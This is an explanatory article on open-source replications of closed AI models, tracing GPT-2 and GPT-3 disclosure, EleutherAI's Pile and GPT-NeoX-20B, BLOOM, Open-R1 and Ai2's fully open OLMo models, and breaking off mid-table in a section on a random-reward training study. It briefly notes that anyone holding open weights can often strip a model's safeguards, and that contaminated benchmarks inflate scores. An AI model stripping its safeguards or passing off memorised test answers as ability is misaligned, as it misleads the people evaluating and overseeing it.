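# Open-source replications of closed AI models and the case against closed research

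## What closed labs publish and what they withhold

Open-source replications of closed AI models are language models that volunteers, academics and non-profit institutes build to resemble commercial systems and release for anyone to download. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large ones. Interest in replication grew in 2020, when OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in a long paper but offered access to it only through a commercial service. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, set out to build an equivalent. BigScience, an international research collaboration, followed with its model BLOOM. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, later began its OLMo series and publishes the training data and records as well as the finished model.

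Many of the people behind these projects think companies do harm by keeping research private to protect a lead. The companies reply that they have good reasons. Known as closed labs, they offer their strongest models only as a paid service and keep the models' inner workings, data and methods private. To judge the dispute, a reader needs to know what labs can keep private and how much of it they used to publish.

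### What goes into a language model

A developer starts from an architecture, the plan of the calculations that turn input text into a prediction. These calculations use a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Anyone who has the plan can write a program with the same structure, but its parameters, and therefore its output, will be random at first.

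In training, the developer feeds the program a large body of text, the training corpus, and adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. The corpus is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training settings fix the size of the batches, the size of each adjustment and how the adjustments shrink as training goes on. An outsider who lacks the settings has to find workable ones by trial and error, and each failed trial at full scale is expensive. The training code runs the training across many processors. A capable team can write its own code from a good description, but it will differ from the original in small ways, and outsiders cannot check the original for mistakes.

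The corpus matters most to people who want to test a developer's claims. They can use it to check whether the questions in a benchmark (a standard test) were in the training text, search for private or copyrighted material, or train a second model on the same text with one thing changed. Without it, outsiders must rely largely on the developer's word about whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

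Computing power is the one ingredient that no developer can publish. Outsiders have to buy, borrow or beg it, but they can work out how much they need if they know the model's size and the length of its training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, set out the sum. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, and working out the adjustments brings the total to three times that. Training therefore takes about

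6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and went through 300 billion tokens, which makes 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or roughly ten years' work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second.

Training produces the weights, which are the learned values of the model's parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, inspect it and alter it without repeating the training. Developers often save copies partway through training, called checkpoints, which let researchers follow how a model acquires an ability. Developers then usually turn the finished text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model through further stages, together called post-training. A person without the weights can only send text to the developer's service and read what comes back, for as long as the developer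 keeps that version running.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI first withheld a model on principle in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 8 million web pages. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), came with a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but OpenAI kept back the dataset, the training code and the full weights. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but argued that delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

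OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared larger ones with selected partners. Nine months after first announcing the model, it released the full weights, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also cited a survey by partners at Cornell University, in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little risk. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI had given no commercial reason for the delay.

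OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights, training code and corpus private. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened the OpenAI API, a service through which approved customers could send text to its models and receive a completion. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call on another. Customers could also tune a model on their own examples, but only inside the service, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the API before it could go live. Academics could apply for a separate research programme, which began with what OpenAI called a very limited number of places and soon had tens of thousands of applicants. That September Microsoft (2020) announced that it was licensing GPT-3 exclusively, while OpenAI (2020) assured existing users that the deal would not affect their access.

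The GPT-3 paper disclosed a lot by later standards. Brown and colleagues listed the design of eight models, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The largest, GPT-3 itself, has 96 layers, works on up to 2,048 tokens at a time and was trained on batches of 3.2 million tokens. They also gave the learning rate, which rose over the first 375 million tokens and then fell to a tenth of its peak over 260 billion. They named the type of processor and reported how much computation they used to train each model.

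"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, describes some of the training data precisely and some of it vaguely. Sixty per cent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. The paper includes the filtering rule. OpenAI used a classifier to score each page from 0 to 1 for its similarity to better-quality text, then kept or dropped the page by a random draw that favoured higher scores. Under the published formula, a page scoring 0.9 had about a two-in-five chance of being kept, and a page scoring zero had about a one-in-500 chance. Another 22 per cent of the mix came from pages linked on the web, 3 per cent from English Wikipedia, and 16 per cent from two collections named Books1 and Books2, which the paper describes only as "internet-based books corpora".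 An outsider could imitate the web portion but could not tell which books were in the two collections.

The paper also reports that a bug left some benchmark questions in the corpus after the team had tried to remove them, and that retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues measured the overlap for each benchmark and left out several tests that the corpus contained almost entirely. This showed readers the size of the problem, but they could not repeat the check without the corpus.

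With GPT-3's paper, an outside team could aim for a similar model and knew how much computing power it would take, but could not make the same model because the paper left out a few details. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that EleutherAI expected its own model to differ from GPT-3 at least in the parts of the architecture that OpenAI had not disclosed.

### GPT-4 and the end of the recipe

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes a single paragraph to how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the same broad family of designs as GPT-3. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then adjusted it with human feedback. The report gives no further details of architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. It also omits the model's size, which OpenAI had published for GPT-3 three years earlier. OpenAI attributed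 these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Most of the GPT-4 Technical Report covers what the model can do, with results on dozens of exams and benchmarks, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. One technical section describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error rate in advance from much smaller models, using a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the error and C is the computing power spent on training. This is a real scientific result, and the report includes a graph of it, but OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's computing power equals 1, which hides the actual figure. The report also omits the parameter and token counts, so readers cannot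 multiply them to estimate the computing power, as they could for GPT-3.

### Measuring disclosure across the industry

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a wider view than GPT-4 alone. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled it since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and code; 30 cover the model itself, including its size, tested abilities and risks; and 36 cover what happens after release, from usage figures to incident handling.

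The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score at 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4.

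The drop in the average overstates the change in behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored badly. The other nine companies average about 49, which is still below 58 but by half as much. The rise in 2024 also overstates the change, since much of it came from companies filling in reports at the researchers' request. In 2025 only 30 per cent of the companies approached agreed to do that, down from 74 per cent.

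The individual indicators are better evidence than the average. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture. Withholding these details had been striking in the GPT-4 report but had since become common practice. Only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Brown and colleagues had tabulated this overlap in 2020 and disclosed a bug in their attempt to remove it.

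### Three grades of release

The index also shows that publishing weights is different from disclosing methods. DeepSeek and Alibaba both let anyone download their models, but scored 32 and 26. People often blur this distinction by calling any downloadable model "open source". OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), from a British industry body, describes the term's meaning in AI as unresolved and finds that usage has moved towards "open weight". An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code, checkpoints and training records.

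Each grade has current examples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is closed. It took first place on a prominent capability ranking in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is open-weight. Ai2's Olmicro is fully open. Wiggers (2026) presents it in *Introducing Olmicro* as a set of five models for research on modest hardware.

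| Grade | What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through the developer's service | Send text and read replies; tune the model if the service allows it | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
| Open-weight | The weights | Run, inspect and alter the model on their own machines | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code, checkpoints and training records | All of the above, and also check the data and repeat or vary the training | Olmicro (Ai2) |

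The examples vary widely in strength. Olmicro's largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, while GPT-3 has about 65 times as many. Full openness is also rare among prominent releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open models. None came with the training data account requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

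### The reasons closed labs give

OpenAI has publicly given two main reasons for withholding model weights and technical details, commercial advantage and misuse. When it launched its service in 2020, it argued that sales would pay for its research, safety and policy work. It also said its models were so expensive to run that few organisations apart from large companies could have used the weights anyway, whereas a service would reach smaller firms. By 2023 the company was citing competition, which is a reason to withhold more than the weights. A company can sell access while keeping only the weights private, but to stay ahead of rivals it must also withhold the model's size, data mix and training method, because a competitor could profit from knowing any of these without ever seeing the weights.

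The misuse argument for withholding weights is that a company keeps control of a model it runs itself. It can watch how people use the model, cut off a spammer or tighten the rules when a new danger appears. Once it has published the weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone who has them can often remove the safeguards. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that with the weights, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware, where the company could not monitor them. OpenAI has since applied this principle more strictly within its own service. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported, the company restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users.

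A later section considers whether these reasons justify how much labs withhold. OpenAI has not claimed that withholding works permanently. In the 2024 comment, it acknowledged that open weights help academic research and let people adapt models to their own needs, and it expected the abilities of that year's best models to spread widely eventually. It suggested that limiting access to models that posed severe risks could allow time to strengthen defences. It had made a similar argument about GPT-2 five years earlier.

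## How outsiders rebuilt closed models

Anyone who set out to copy GPT-3 in 2020 could work from OpenAI's paper, but they had to write the training code, collect the text and find the processors themselves.

### EleutherAI and the Pile

In July 2020 a few people on Discord, a chat service, formed a group called EleutherAI to try to rebuild a closed model. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. The group had no formal membership and paid nobody. Anyone could join the server, read almost all of the discussion and offer to help. This let newcomers start work quickly, but volunteers also drifted away or delivered work late.

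Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, still had access to many TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, through a Google research programme he had used for earlier work on GPT-2. According to EleutherAI's (2021) history of its first year, nobody expected to get very far with them.

GPT-3's training corpus was secret, and the volunteers found ordinary Common Crawl pages too poor to rely on, so they spent months building their own corpus, the Pile. Their paper, *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), was posted on New Year's Day 2021 and lists 22 sources that together hold 825 GiB of English text. Filtered web pages make up 18 per cent of the training mix, biomedical papers 14 per cent and a book collection called Books3 12 per cent. The rest includes computer code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron.

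Parts of the Pile imitate what OpenAI had disclosed about its training data. One part consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2. The team also repeated the better sources, as OpenAI had for GPT-3, so Wikipedia appears three times in each pass through the dataset. OpenAI had disclosed nothing the team could imitate for books, and the Pile's Books3 collection came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site.

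The volunteers also used the Pile to look for gaps in GPT-3's reading. They paid to run samples from each source through OpenAI's service and measured how badly GPT-3 predicted them. Some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, so they trained a much smaller model on the Pile as a yardstick and calculated for each source

Δ = (GPT-3's error on the source − GPT-3's error on the Reddit-linked pages) − (the yardstick's error on the source − the yardstick's error on the Reddit-linked pages)

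A high Δ means that GPT-3 does worse on a source than the difficulty of the text would suggest, probably because its training data included little text of that kind. This evidence is indirect because the model used for comparison was far smaller than GPT-3. GPT-3's unadjusted error was high on many of the sources, including academic writing.

### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

EleutherAI's first models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The group thought of them as practice and left them on its hard drives for months before releasing the weights on 21 March 2021. They were weaker than OpenAI's equivalents. In the results accompanying the group's later *GPT-J 6B*, the larger GPT-Neo scores below the GPT-3 model of the same size on all four tests with accuracy figures, although it took about 40 per cent more computation to train.

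EleutherAI released GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, in June 2021. Aran Komatsuzaki, who proposed the project, wrote that its design and settings closely followed those of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ben Wang wrote new training code for TPUs. Training on 402 billion tokens from the Pile dataset took about five weeks, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021).

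| Test | What the model must do | GPT-J (6B) | GPT-3 (6.7B) | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 69.7% | 70.3% | 76.2% |
| Winogrande | Work out which noun a pronoun refers to | 65.3% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the sensible continuation | 66.1% | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| PIQA | Pick the workable way to do an everyday task | 76.5% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

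GPT-J scored within two points of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on every test and beat it on one. OpenAI reported the GPT-3 figures itself, and EleutherAI warned that the scores might be hard to compare because the two groups posed the questions differently. EleutherAI therefore ran its own test software on Curie, a model OpenAI sold through its service and outsiders believed to be the same version of GPT-3. Curie scored 69.3, 65.6, 68.5 and 77.9 per cent, which was still close to GPT-J's results. Contamination is harder to rule out, because OpenAI had failed to remove some test questions from GPT-3's corpus and EleutherAI had not tried to remove any from the Pile.

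GPT-J matched a small version of GPT-3, but the full model scored almost 13 points higher on HellaSwag. GPT-J's developers also had free use of Google's hardware. In *Import AI 253*, Jack Clark (2021), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying computing power for replications without really acknowledging it. He contrasted this with EleutherAI, which had published its reasons, even if he did not agree with all of them.

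### GPT-NeoX-20B and the gaps in the recipe

EleutherAI still wanted a model of GPT-3's full size. The day after it published the Pile paper, it announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. CoreWeave would lend the graphics processors (GPUs), and EleutherAI would thank it publicly, try to make the finished model smaller and cheaper to run, and publish the weights. No money changed hands. By mid-2021 the volunteers had code that could train a model with 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide GPU shortage delayed them. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters that they had trained on 96 GPUs.

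Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, explain how they chose the settings. Testing many combinations at full scale would have cost too much, so they started from OpenAI's. They copied the batch size of GPT-3's largest model, about 3.15 million tokens, and ran 150,000 batches, or roughly 472 billion tokens. For the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, OpenAI had published no value for a 20-billion-parameter model. It had used 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ at 13 billion parameters and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 175 billion, and the team interpolated between the two. (Their paper prints the result as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which falls outside that range and is presumably a slip for 0.97 × 10⁻⁴.)

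Elsewhere, Black and colleagues departed from GPT-3 on purpose. They used a newer way of representing the order of words, ran two parts of each layer side by side to save time, and built a new tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) that uses fewer tokens for the blank space in computer code. They also made a mistake in the code for each layer and noticed it too late to restart, though small-scale tests suggested that it did no harm. Because of all these differences, they thought OpenAI's settings were almost certainly no longer the best ones for their model.

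GPT-NeoX-20B beat its nearest open competitor, Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model, in 22 of 32 comparisons, lost four and tied six. Part of its lead must come from its greater size. The comparisons with GPT-3 were less complete because the team could not afford to run every test through OpenAI's paid service. They often could not explain the differences they did find, and they called GPT-3's training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor".

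GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on the Pile, consistently beat GPT-3 and FairSeq at arithmetic. This may not mean that the Pile teaches a model to calculate, because other researchers had searched the Pile and found that GPT-J did best on the sums that appeared in it most often. Black and colleagues saw no reason why GPT-3 should be different, but they could not check because neither OpenAI nor Meta had released the training data.

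### BLOOM

BigScience took on the same task with public money and many more people. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and a group of French language researchers won a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer south of Paris, and then opened the project to others. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022), the grant was worth €3 million and over 1,000 researchers took part. The final training run took 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022, and BigScience released its language model, BLOOM, six days later.

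BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) say they considered copying an existing model exactly but chose to test possible improvements on small models first. They still relied on OpenAI's paper for settings such as how long the learning rate rises at the start and how far it may fall. Training went fairly smoothly. One or two of the 384 GPUs failed each week, and spare machines took over.

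BLOOM differs most from GPT-3 in its training corpus, ROOTS. It holds 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and only about 30 per cent of it is English. BigScience started with eight widely spoken languages and let any three participants fluent in another language add it if they took charge of choosing its sources. Fluent speakers also set the filters for each language. Even so, 38 per cent of the corpus came from Common Crawl, because hand-picked sources could not supply enough text for a model of this size.

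BigScience could distribute only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS, BLOOM's training data, because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners. Researchers who needed the rest had to apply for access. BLOOM's weights are free to download, but their licence forbids 13 kinds of use that BigScience considered harmful, whereas standard open-source licences, such as the one on GPT-J, allow any use. BLOOM is therefore more open than an ordinary open-weight model but not fully open.

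BLOOM's obvious rival was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to match GPT-3, which appeared in May 2022. Le Scao and colleagues compared the two on part of SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests. BLOOM was generally behind OPT when the prompt contained no worked example, but with one example it was ahead on four tasks and level on the others. These results are weak evidence of which model was better, because on most of the tasks both models' average scores were close to chance.

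On HELM, a broader English test suite from Stanford, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3, but less accurate than OPT and the improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling by then. BLOOM did better outside English, beating OPT at summarising text in several languages. It scored 45.0 on a standard scale for translating English to French, compared with 42.0 for M2M-100, a much smaller system built specially for translation. Its translations between Swahili and Yoruba, both scarce in ROOTS, were very poor.

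### What the computing figures explain

The 6 × parameters × tokens rule puts these models on one scale.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 402 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 67 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 24 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.1 |

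EleutherAI trained all its models with far less compute than GPT-3 used. GPT-NeoX-20B used less than a fifth as much, and GPT-J less than a twentieth. BigScience's BLOOM used almost a quarter more compute than GPT-3 and matched it on the HELM benchmark, two years after GPT-3 came out.

The last column matters because of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a paper that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published in the month BLOOM's training began. DeepMind had trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computation. It concluded that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, it trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly beat GPT-3 and a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained with the same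 amount of computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

BLOOM was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter. At ten times that ratio, or 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. BLOOM's compute budget would then have covered a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. BigScience could hardly have switched to that plan, since training was under way and ROOTS, its training dataset, held only 341 billion tokens. It added only 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

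So the ratio helps to explain why BLOOM got less from its computing time than it might have. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, BLOOM solved 15.5 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 15.4 per cent, with about a seventh of the computation and a similar share of code in its corpus. (Given 100 attempts at each problem, BLOOM was well ahead, by 55 per cent to 41.)

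The ratio of tokens to parameters cannot explain why BLOOM did not beat GPT-3 in English. GPT-3 had an even lower ratio and used less computation in total, so BLOOM should have done slightly better. One likely reason it did not is that BLOOM was trained on far less English. Another is a layer that BigScience added to keep training stable, although its own experiments had shown that the layer hurt performance on tasks without worked examples. A ratio of 20 gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but a developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run may sensibly go far above it, as GPT-J did.

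### What secrecy cost the replicators

Ben Cottier, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022, tried to estimate how much OpenAI had delayed replications of GPT-3 by not publishing its code and data. His best guess was that GPT-NeoX-20B would have been finished two months earlier if the training code had been public, with a 90 per cent range of one to six months. He estimated that the lack of data, and of code to process it, caused a delay of four weeks, with a range of one to ten. He thought the training code would have saved Meta only about two weeks on OPT-175B, because its staff were more experienced.

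Cottier's estimates for the code and the data are informed guesses. He noted that EleutherAI had worked on its own code for more than a year, mostly part-time, and judged that ready-made code would have saved a significant fraction of that time. The Pile paper reports that removing duplicates from the data took several days, and he supposed that the whole data job took at least ten times as long.

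Cottier also estimated how much OpenAI's disclosures had saved replicators. One researcher with industry experience told him that finding good settings takes perhaps 10 per cent of a project's computation, while Cottier's own guess was 35 per cent. He averaged the two, giving the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, and got 16 per cent. He then halved that because replicators could have borrowed settings from other papers. The resulting 8 per cent comes to about $440,000 for a model like OPT-175B.

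If the two delays simply add up, secrecy accounts for about three of the 19 months between EleutherAI's founding and GPT-NeoX-20B. This fits EleutherAI's own account that it had the code ready and was waiting for GPUs. A lack of money and hardware did more than secrecy to keep outsiders from building a full-size GPT-3. But these estimates cover only the time to build a model, not the questions about GPT-3 that nobody could answer without its training data, such as whether it had memorised the answers to arithmetic problems.

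Cottier expected the leading labs to grow more secretive, and was 70 per cent confident that the top three would publish less on average. The GPT-4 report bore this out within months. He also expected others to keep responding with open releases for at least five years. After that, he thought such releases would more likely than not decline sharply, either because the leaders were too far ahead or because the people releasing models had come to think it too dangerous.

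### Open-R1

By 2025 replicators were also working on models whose weights were already public. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had sold such a model, o1, since 2024 without explaining how it was made. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a report on its method but withheld the training datasets and the full recipe (Fortune, 2025). Within about a week, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* announced a project to rebuild the missing parts.

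Hugging Face's *Open R1* code repository set out a three-step plan. The team would first reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which meant training them on R1's written answers. It would then rebuild DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check. Finally, it would take a model trained only to predict text through the whole sequence of training stages.

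Hugging Face finished the distillation step in May 2025. It released Mixture-of-Thoughts, a set of 350,000 worked solutions in mathematics, coding and science that R1 had generated and the team had verified, along with the code to train on them. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model matches the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size, according to Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B*. The project has not reported completing the other two steps, so it has reproduced only a small model distilled from R1.

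Other researchers built on the public datasets. *OpenThoughts* describes more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose and filter worked solutions. The best recipe produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. This was 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The worked solutions used to train it came from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face had similarly trained an Alibaba model on solutions generated by R1. Both teams could publish every example they trained on, but they depended on models whose developers had never released the original training data.

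## What OLMo releases beyond the weights, and what that makes possible

Ai2 began its OLMo (Open Language Model) series so that researchers could build on models whose training data they could inspect. It released the first OLMo in February 2024, when most downloadable models included little beyond the weights and the code to run them. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) argued in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* that nobody can study a model's biases and risks scientifically without knowing how its developer trained it.

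Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) makes the same case in terms of trust. Weights let people use and adapt a model, but outsiders who want to test a claim about its safety or reliability need the evidence behind that claim. Researchers can still learn from weights alone by examining the model's internal calculations and probing it for memorised text. Without the training data, though, they can't compare the model's behaviour with the text it was trained on.

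### What each part is for

A published corpus lets outsiders check whether test questions were in the training text, which they could not do for GPT-3. Dolma, the corpus for the first OLMo, holds about 2.7 trillion tokens from 4.4 billion documents. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 82 per cent of the tokens, and most of the rest is code, Reddit posts and scientific papers.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, the 2025 successor to OLMo. They looked through a 1 per cent sample of the main corpus and all of the post-training data for the passages closest in meaning to each test question, then had a language model judge samples of the closest matches. At least 49.5 per cent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one post-training dataset.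 Ai2, which reports ZebraLogic scores, had tried to filter out test questions and has since fixed the error.

Reworded copies were more common. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard filter, including the word-overlap check that OpenAI used for GPT-3, caught more than 6.5 per cent of them. The team then trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models from Alibaba on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded questions from a reasoning test, roughly the natural rate of such copies. Scores on the test's other questions rose by 10 to 11 points. These results cast doubt on Ai2's own scores, and nobody outside a closed lab can run the same search on that lab's data.

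Known training data also helps people who build contamination detectors. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tests one on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models that Ai2 had openly trained on practice problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The detector's confidence that the models were contaminated, based on their accuracy, was 99 per cent for Olmo 3 but only 88 per cent for OLMo 2.

Researchers can use checkpoints to see when a model gains an ability. Ai2 published hundreds of them for the first OLMo, along with enough information to reconstruct the exact text in every training batch. A researcher who sees an ability appear between two checkpoints can therefore look up the text the model was trained on in between. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes a Stanford project of this kind, which turned the American school mathematics curriculum into thousands of narrow test questions.

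The code and logs let others repeat a training run. Ai2 did this itself, training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo once on a cluster of AMD chips and once on a cluster of Nvidia chips. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models scored almost the same. Few outsiders could afford to repeat a full run, so in practice they repeat small parts of the training.

Post-training data helps explain an assistant's behaviour, including its faults. Developers train a model on pairs of better and worse replies, which can strengthen habits that nobody intended. *Predictive Data Debugging*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, presents a way to predict from such a dataset which behaviours training will amplify and to find the examples responsible. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training materials to trace unwanted behaviour.

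### Tracing an answer to its sources

In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, which links a model's output to its training text by searching trillions of tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the corpus, retrieves the documents that contain them and ranks those documents by how well their wording matches. The search uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle of the list, discards the other half and repeats. Searching 4 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

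A match shows that a phrase is in the model's training data, but not that the phrase caused the answer. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* suggested that users could tell whether a reply came from memory, recombination or invention, which is more than a word search can establish. A word search also misses paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when researchers renamed the variables in computer code, OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method at finding the source of snippets longer than 15 tokens.

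*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies the tool to moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Little of the output matched the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning and about 1 per cent were in its verdict, though verdicts are also much shorter.

Other researchers try to estimate causes directly. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues studied where a model's social reasoning comes from. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected the answer to a given question, and added up the estimates by document type (Ai2, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, 2026).

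Researchers can check such estimates by removing the documents blamed for a behaviour and training again. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports this test on an OLMo model, using several ways of assigning blame, including variants of Goodfire's. For broad behaviours, removing the blamed examples often worked worse than removing examples at random. Open data allowed researchers to discover that these methods often fail, but they do not yet have a reliable way to explain a behaviour.

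### Pythia and Olmicro

EleutherAI had already built models for this kind of research. In 2023 it released Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and published their data, code and checkpoints. Researchers used them to study how models memorise text and acquire abilities as they grow. But Pythia is now dated. Its largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

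On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro as a modern equivalent. Its five models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and handle up to 64,000 tokens. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. The main training stage for the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, Ai2 reports, so a university group could repeat it. The largest takes a week on 16 such machines.

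Because the models share a recipe, a trend line through the scores of the four smaller ones predicted the largest one's average to within 0.3 points. If that holds for other recipes, researchers can test an idea on small models before paying for a large run.

### The random-reward experiment

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Washington, Ai2 and Berkeley, shows both the value and the limits of open training data. It examines reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight Alibaba model with undisclosed training data, on mathematics problems under five different reward rules, keeping everything else the same. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

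| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
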